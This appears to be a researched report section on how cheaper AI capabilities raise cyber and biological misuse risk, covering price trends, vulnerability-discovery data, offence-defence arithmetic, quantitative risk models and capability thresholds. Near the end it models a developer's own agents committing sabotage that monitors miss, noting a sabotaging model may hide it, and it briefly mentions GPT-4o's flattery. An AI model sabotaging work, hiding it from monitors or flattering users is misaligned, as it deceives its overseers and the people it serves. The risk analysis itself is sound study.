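Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper and more efficient computing. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the biggest spenders, gets more performance for the same money. Dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first at the largest developers and spread later.

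Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 per question in under 18 months, according to the summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Chip performance per dollar rises only about 1.5-fold a year, so most of the fall must come from better models and software, or from developers accepting lower profits. The operator of a frozen model would get only part of this cost reduction.

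The price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The table applies these rates to an ability that costs $10,000 per use when it first appears. The last column assumes that the rate slows evenly over the first two years and then stays constant.

| Time since the ability appeared | Price with a steady 13-fold yearly fall | Price with a fall that slows |
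|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $770 | $270 |
| 2 years | $59 | $28 |
| 3 years | $4.60 | $6 |

With the slowing rate, far more people can afford the ability in the first year, so defenders have less time to prepare. After three years, the two assumptions give similar prices.

None of this shows that dangerous abilities get cheaper at the same rate. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, and prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles but 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that prices fell more slowly on tests with randomised elements, which suggests that developers had partly trained their models for the tests without them. A smooth average can also hide a sudden fall in the price of one ability. On FrontierMath, costs hardly moved for a year and then dropped steeply in mid-2026.

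The price of AI also matters less when an attack has other large costs. Suppose an attack needs $100,000 of laboratory equipment and $10,000 of AI use. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI cuts the total by only about 8 percent. For a hacker who already has a computer, the same fall could cut the total by more than 90 percent.

New abilities start out expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running models at the frontier rises 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of any fixed level of ability falls. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4, according to Semafor's *AI price war begins*. While an ability is available only through a developer's service, the developer can refuse harmful requests and block users. It loses that control once people can download a model with the same ability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights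 and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier.

Lower prices also increase usage. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that token use grew more than 25-fold in a year as capable models got cheaper, so rare failures should also have become more frequent.

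### Whether discoveries have sped up

If these routes to harm are growing, public records should show it. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a study for METR, Cunningham and Rush (2026) looked for changes in the rate of discovery, using data up to August 2026. They found that the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply, discovery in mathematics had accelerated somewhat, and the rate of improvement in algorithms had not clearly changed. The table shows the flaws disclosed in four widely used products or groups of products.

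| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Counted up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 11× |
| cURL | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 8× |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 2.8× |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 2.5× |

Much of the increase in recorded flaws at OpenSSL and cURL is credited to AI, but only 11 percent of Firefox's flaws in 2026 and 1.3 percent of Microsoft's are. Many reporters may not mention that they used AI. Most of the AI-credited flaws in cURL were minor, but the number of cURL flaws rated above "low" rose from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026.

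Monthly preprints in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists. In August, Cunningham and Rush considered this weak evidence of acceleration, but their finding is already out of date because OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem the following month. They also tracked seven measures of algorithmic progress, including the speed of training small models and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. None showed a clear change in pace, although AI had set some of the recent records.

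The researchers offer several possible reasons for the difference. People may have spent much more on AI searches for security flaws, models may be better suited to that work, or AI companies may be keeping better algorithms secret. The first explanation would fit the idea of a risk surface well, since the same models would have widened one route much more than another simply because people ran more copies of them on it. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the researchers warn that mistakes probably remain.

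The security company VulnCheck reported 45 percent more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more flaws that attackers are known to have used. This may mean that defenders are fixing flaws in time, but it is too early to be sure because attackers often use a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

### When defenders gain enough to offset the harm

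A defender who finds a security flaw first can fix it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that defenders can also use the abilities that help attackers, such as understanding code and searching tirelessly in parallel. The offence–defence balance, meaning the relative advantage of one side over the other, can change when both sides get more resources. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) on this question.

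A small calculation shows how the advantage can shift back and forth between attacker and defender. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each side has a 5 percent chance of finding each flaw. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker needs to find one that the defender missed. Then both sides search ten times as hard as they did at first, and later a hundred times as hard.

| Search effort on both sides | Chance that a side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
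|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5% | 62% |
| 10× | 40% | 99.6% |
| 100× | 99.4% | 11% |

The first increase helps the attacker, because both sides find more flaws but the defender rarely finds the same ones as the attacker. By the last row, the defender has found nearly all the flaws. Equal growth in resources can therefore raise risk before lowering it, and tenfold growth may end while risk is still elevated.

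The last row also requires everyone to install the fixes. An organisation that doesn't is almost certain to have a flaw the attacker can use. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about such organisations, which run old systems with little money and can't invest as large technology companies do. Whole countries could be in the same position if high prices or another country's export rules keep them from using the best models.

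The time people need to review reports can also slow defence. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how a model can write a plausible but false report of a flaw in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it. If a project's volunteers can review 20 reports a week and the number it receives rises from 10 to 100, the backlog grows by 80 a week, and reports of real flaws wait alongside the false ones.

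There is some direct evidence that attackers have no built-in advantage. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked and defended the same systems in live contests. When the defending agents had to keep their services running, the difference between the two sides' success rates was not statistically significant. However, both sides started at the same time, whereas real defenders such as hospitals may take months to install an update.

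Timing probably matters most. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use their strongest models to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. At Epoch AI's average rate, the price of a given ability falls about 1.9-fold in three months and 169-fold in two years. A company that installs fixes within three months therefore faces few new attackers in that time, far fewer than a factory that updates its machines every two years.

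In biology, defenders may not be able to keep up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biosecurity already favours attackers and that AI may add to their advantage. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, whereas a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. When an AI ability is this hard to defend against, Pilz and colleagues advise governments to prepare ways of limiting its spread before it becomes cheap.

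### Routes nobody listed

A list of routes to harm can only include those somebody has thought of. The EU's Code requires developers to assess weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation, and asks them to look for other routes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, groups routes more broadly into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and states that these groups are not exhaustive.

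Risk managers could not list every point of attack even before AI, and general-purpose models make the problem worse because people can use them for almost anything. *The Infinite Surface* (Yee-Sobraques, 2026) argues that AI makes such a list impossible, whereas earlier disasters had a traceable entry point, such as the software update behind the CrowdStrike outage. But investigators traced that entry point after the outage, and few risk managers had listed it beforehand.

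Developers tend to miss abilities and behaviors they aren't testing for, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o's flattery. Even after a model stops changing, users can discover harmful uses that its developer missed. If one request in a hundred million would reveal such a use, someone will find it after about ten days at ten million requests a day, or after one day on ten times the hardware. With the extra hardware, the developer may also learn of it sooner if it tracks incidents.

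Such a record can also give a rough idea of how much is missing from the list. Ecologists estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will be a new species by dividing the number of species they have seen exactly once by the total number of animals caught. If a developer has logged 200 incidents, including 12 kinds that occurred only once, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 6 percent. The estimate holds only while the model and its users stay much the same, and it doesn't measure how serious the next new kind will be. Developers therefore also need limits that don't depend on identifying the danger in advance, such as a cap on what an agent may spend or a short list of the systems it may access.

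## Risk models: turning a capability into an estimate of harm

A list of routes to harm doesn't show how much harm to expect on each. A risk model estimates this by setting out the steps from a capability to a harm and putting a number on each step. For crimes that people commit with AI's help, the basic formula is

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

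Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year to break into a company and extort money. If 2 percent of attempts succeed and each success does $5 million of damage, the groups succeed 20 times a year and do $100 million of damage. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, they succeed 80 times a year and the damage quadruples to $400 million.

The chance of success is usually a product too, with one factor for each stage of the attack. An attack might have four stages with success rates of 40, 50, 25 and 40 percent, each given that the earlier stages worked, so its overall chance of success is 2 percent. A model that raises the third rate from 25 to 50 percent doubles the expected damage. Even perfect help with a stage that already works 85 percent of the time would increase expected damage by only 18 percent.

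### Which factors compute, memory and price move

The table changes one factor at a time, then all of them together. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Change | Main effect | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $100 million |
| Larger training run, or more inference compute per attempt | Success rate rises from 2% to 4% | $200 million |
| More chip memory, so more agents at once | Attempts per group rise from 10 to 20 | $200 million |
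| Lower prices | 50 new groups join, half as successful as the others | $125 million |
| All of these | All of these | $500 million |

The hypothetical developer's memory can hold about five times as many long-context agents, but attempts only double here because the groups still need people to negotiate ransoms and launder money. More memory could also raise the success rate if an attack needs more context than the old system can hold. A more capable model might increase the damage per successful attack by letting the same groups attack larger companies.

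The factors can't always be estimated separately. For example, lower prices increase the number of groups by 50 percent but the damage by only 25 percent, because the new groups are less skilled.

### The six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method for producing numbers like these. The method was developed at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management.

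The first step is to choose scenarios. For cyberattacks, the researchers form about 560 combinations of attacker type, target and method. They keep a few plausible ones that have been common in the past and in which AI is likely to help. This favours familiar attacks over new ones, but they consider this acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months.

Next, they break each scenario into the formula's factors and the attack into stages. An attacker can complete some stages in more than one way. If phishing works 30 percent of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 20 percent of the time, an attacker who can independently try both gets in 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44 percent of the time. Smaller stages are easier to match to a benchmark, but a very detailed model leaves out routes that an expert judging the whole attack might have considered.

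The third step is to estimate every factor for a world without AI, using past attack rates and incident reports. A specialist then reviews the estimates. To test this review, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system used as evidence about the factors. The researchers mostly use benchmarks, because trials with people are expensive and soon go out of date. A suitable benchmark is widely accepted, resembles the stage being assessed and is still too hard for the best models.

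In the fifth step, experts estimate the uplift, meaning how much AI raises each factor. They consider a benchmark task, assume it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and estimate the factor for attackers who have that model. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them privately, without having to agree. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

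The last step combines the estimates by simulation. The factors are linked in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which probabilities depend on which others. Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert considers plausible, and calculates the harm. Many runs give a distribution of possible harm instead of a single figure.

For quantities such as the number of attempts, the average of an expert's range is

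mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

where the lowest and highest values are limits fitted to the expert's answers. With limits of 5 and 45 and a most likely value of 10, the mean is 15, because the range extends much further upwards than downwards.

The uncertainties also multiply. Suppose the 90 percent range for each of the four factors in the extortion example runs from a third of its median to three times its median. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the range for total damage is a factor of nine either way, from $11 million to $900 million. The median is still $100 million, but the mean is about $240 million. If all four errors go in the same direction, the range widens to a factor of 81 either way. Murray and colleagues' simplified network leaves out some connections between factors, such as the extra attackers who might join in once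 success becomes more likely.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Its indicators were Cybench and BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The best scores at the time were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench.

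Compared with no AI, the AI of late 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most in phishing. An AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised the estimate further. Depending on the scenario, most of the increase came from the number of attackers, the success rate or the damage per attack, but never from the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts' responses cited a shortage of infrastructure and the risk of getting caught as limits on attempts. Among the stages of an attack, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

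Human experts estimated the uplift in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security specialists. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

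This affects the two scenarios in which harm seemed to fall, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts sometimes thought current AI would hinder a skilled attacker, but they also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline did. In the earlier example, keeping the most likely value at 10 but setting the limits at 8 and 12 would lower the mean from 15 to 10, as if AI had cut the number of attempts by a third. Part of the estimated fall is therefore probably an artefact of the ranges' shape.

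Uncertainty grew with the AI's assumed capability in almost every scenario. The human experts' distribution was so lopsided that its mean lay above the middle half of the simulated results, which means a minority of very high estimates largely determined the expected harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the heavy reliance on simulated experts is a good reason to follow that advice.

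### What a benchmark score means to an expert

An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), shows where much of the disagreement comes from. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked security experts about one stage of an attack on a large company, creating working malware, and told them that a criminal group without AI succeeds 25 percent of the time. The experts then considered five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours.

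The experts put the success rate at 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time and at 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Seven experts completed the two-hour workshop, and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding the question.

The remaining five had worked in two separate groups. For a model that could solve the fourth task, the three experts in one group gave 55 to 60 percent and the two in the other gave 33 percent. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so such a model would help them a lot. The second thought that tidy exercises show little about real malware, which has to work in a messy environment. If two groups agreed completely about the model's test results but disagreed this much about each of an attack's four stages, their estimates of total harm would differ about tenfold.

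### Biological risk

Attacks with engineered viruses are so rare that past frequencies offer little guidance. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. The model's six factors include how many people have the skills, how many of those would try, and how likely an attack is to start an epidemic.

Righetti estimates a 0.15 percent chance of such an epidemic each year, rising to 1 percent if AI enables another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and Righetti values the additional harm at about $100 billion. The 14,000 is an average over many years, nearly all of them without an attack, because a 1 percent chance per year means about one epidemic a century. The 90 percent range for the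 higher probability is 0.15 to 13 percent, so its lower end equals the central estimate without AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent for 2028, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

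A laboratory trial showed that a model's good test results can overstate how much it helps people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn tasks involved in making a virus. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

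The difference could easily be due to chance. By a standard approximation, the top of the 95 percent range for AI's effect on the completion rate is about seven percentage points, so a ten-point increase like the one in Righetti's scenario looks unlikely for these models, novices and tasks. AI may still have helped. The group with AI got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

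Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that the median forecaster predicted a 27 percent success rate with AI, while the actual rate was 5.2 percent. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40 percent. People with a strong forecasting record were the most accurate, but their forecast of 16 percent was still about three times the actual rate.

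In these studies, experts expected AI to pass a difficult test later than it did, and to help a beginner in a laboratory more than it did. The first error lowers a risk estimate and the second raises it, but nobody could have counted on them to cancel out.

The later survey also suggests caution about conditional forecasts. AI had already matched the virologists by then, but the panel's median estimate for a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 percent, compared with the earlier conditional forecast of 1.5 percent. The forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results lowered their median to 0.2 percent. The panels and definitions differed somewhat, so the surveys don't prove that anyone changed their mind. Still, a forecaster who had switched to 1.5 percent once o3 passed the test would have been well above the later consensus.

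### The case against numbers, and the reply

Critics of numerical risk estimates argue that the numbers look more precise than the evidence allows. There may be no past cases to learn from. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, which summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused, so an estimate for such an event depends almost entirely on judgement.

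Experts using similar risk models can also reach very different conclusions, as Righetti notes they have for nuclear terrorism. Averages can hide rare disasters that account for most of the expected harm. A company that wants to release an AI model could choose assumptions that keep the estimate just below the limit.

Supporters of numerical estimates reply that somebody who calls a risk "low" has also made assumptions about attackers and their chances of success, but nobody else can see or check them. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, other people can find out which assumption was wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant uplift" is much harder to disprove. A model can also show that people disagree about only one stage of the attack, which researchers can then study.

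Comparisons are often more reliable than absolute figures, because an error that affects both sides of a comparison cancels out. Righetti's estimate rises about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1 percent. The median estimate from eleven reviewers rises sixfold, from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, although their own ranges were wide. The increases are similar partly because the reviewers used the same model. Still, the agreement supports using such estimates to compare safeguards or decide what to study next, and being much more suspicious of claims that the absolute risk is acceptably low.

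Other industries set numerical limits on risk. The US aviation regulator limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours. Aviation has decades of flights and accidents to check such figures against, whereas AI developers release new models every few months.

### What a full link from compute to harm still needs

In principle, a forecaster could already predict a benchmark score from compute and then use a risk model to convert the score into an estimate of harm. The first problem is that the benchmarks become too easy. By July 2026 the top score on Cybench was about 93 percent. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) therefore rejected Cybench as an indicator in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, less than a year after the SaferAI researchers had run their simulations with it. Time horizons would stay useful for longer, but experts would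 first have to estimate what a given horizon means for a real attack.

Forecasters also need more trials with people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that evaluations rarely involve representative numbers of human participants. Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. Repeating the same trial with each generation of models would show how uplift grows with capability.

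Data on actual harm are poor even for ordinary crime. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts worldwide cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The full report, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), also covers how much uplift would cause $10 billion or $1 billion of extra damage. Relative to the central estimate, these are increases of 2 percent and 0.2 percent, too small to detect in a total this uncertain.

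Narrower predictions are easier to check. For example, one of the SaferAI models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will launch many more attacks, enough for security companies to notice. It would still be hard to show that AI caused the increase, because AI models, criminals and defences all change at the same time.

The SaferAI models leave out the defenders' response, on the grounds that attackers usually adopt new tools sooner. They also assume that attackers can get around a model's safeguards. Both assumptions can make the estimates too high. In the extortion example, if defenders used the same AI to stop half of the otherwise successful attacks, the final estimate would fall from $500 million to $250 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the risk of an epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza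 virus, up from a baseline of 0.3 percent. They put it at 0.4 percent if developers also prevented people from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, which would remove about 90 percent of the increase.

Harm without a human attacker needs a different formula. For a developer's own agents, it might be

expected harm = agent sessions × chance of a harmful action × chance that monitoring misses it × damage

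Suppose a developer runs 100,000 sessions a day, one in a million involves serious sabotage, and monitors catch 90 percent of these. That gives about 37 cases a year, of which monitors miss about four. With ten times as many sessions, they would miss about 37 a year if they still caught 90 percent.

Harm from loss of control has no baseline from a world without AI, and the factors are unlikely to be independent. A model that is more likely to sabotage may also be better at hiding it, and all of its copies could start to misbehave in the same week. Murray and colleagues believe their method can cover loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

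### From a tolerable harm to a capability threshold

A risk model can also be run backwards, from the harm people will accept to the capability that would cause it. This requires someone to set a limit on acceptable harm, which developers rarely do. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but sets no acceptable probability for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework 10 percent on this point.

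Suppose a government accepts $1 billion a year of extra damage from AI-assisted cybercrime, and the extortion scenario represents a tenth of the total. The scenario's share is then $100 million on top of the $100 million that would happen anyway. If wider access to AI raises the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,500, the highest acceptable success rate is

$200 million / (1,500 × $5 million) = 2.7 percent

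The next step is to find the capability that produces this success rate. Suppose experts estimate a success rate of 2.5 percent for attackers with a model that reliably completes one-hour hacking tasks, and 4 percent with one that completes four-hour tasks. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale of task length gives a threshold of about 70 minutes.

If the hypothetical developer's current model can do one-hour tasks, it is just below the threshold. By the earlier estimate, a new model trained with ten times the compute and the same algorithms would have a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, or 2.8 hours. That corresponds to a success rate of about 3.6 percent and $171 million of extra damage. Safeguards would have to keep about 42 percent of attackers from using the model to stay within the limit, assuming that harm is proportional to the number of attackers who can use it.

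The calculation so far uses central estimates. If the true extra damage could be nine times the estimate, a developer would need to keep the central estimate below about $11 million to be 95 percent sure of staying within the limit. The current model would already cause an estimated $87.5 million in damage with unrestricted access, so its safeguards would have to keep out 87 percent of attackers. Using a cautious estimate instead of a central one affects the result more than the tenfold increase in compute does.

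Anterola and colleagues tried this with real data, starting from GovAI's $500 billion. They estimated that if a model could complete an entire attack on a test network, public access to it would have to fall to about 1.5 percent of its normal level to keep the extra damage below $1 billion a year. This implies about $67 billion of extra damage a year with full public access. They chose many of the inputs themselves, as an illustration, and they compared a yearly total with a legal limit for single incidents. With GovAI's lowest baseline, $100 billion, the extra damage would be about $13 billion, so full public access would still exceed the limit, though the 1.5 percent figure would rise. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to calculate a threshold.

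Their proposed threshold for cyberattacks doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model crosses it if its success rate on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step test attack, is distinguishable from zero with 100 million tokens per attempt. To guard against a chance result, they require the lower end of a statistical interval for that rate to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success is enough, since one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent. Real protection against a fluke would require a second success or a minimum success rate.

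Two models had crossed this threshold by April 2026, so it no longer provides advance warning. Anterola and colleagues propose higher thresholds for finding new software flaws and for breaking into well-defended networks without human help. These are closer to what the newest models can do, and a developer with ten times the compute would need them to decide which safeguards to build next.
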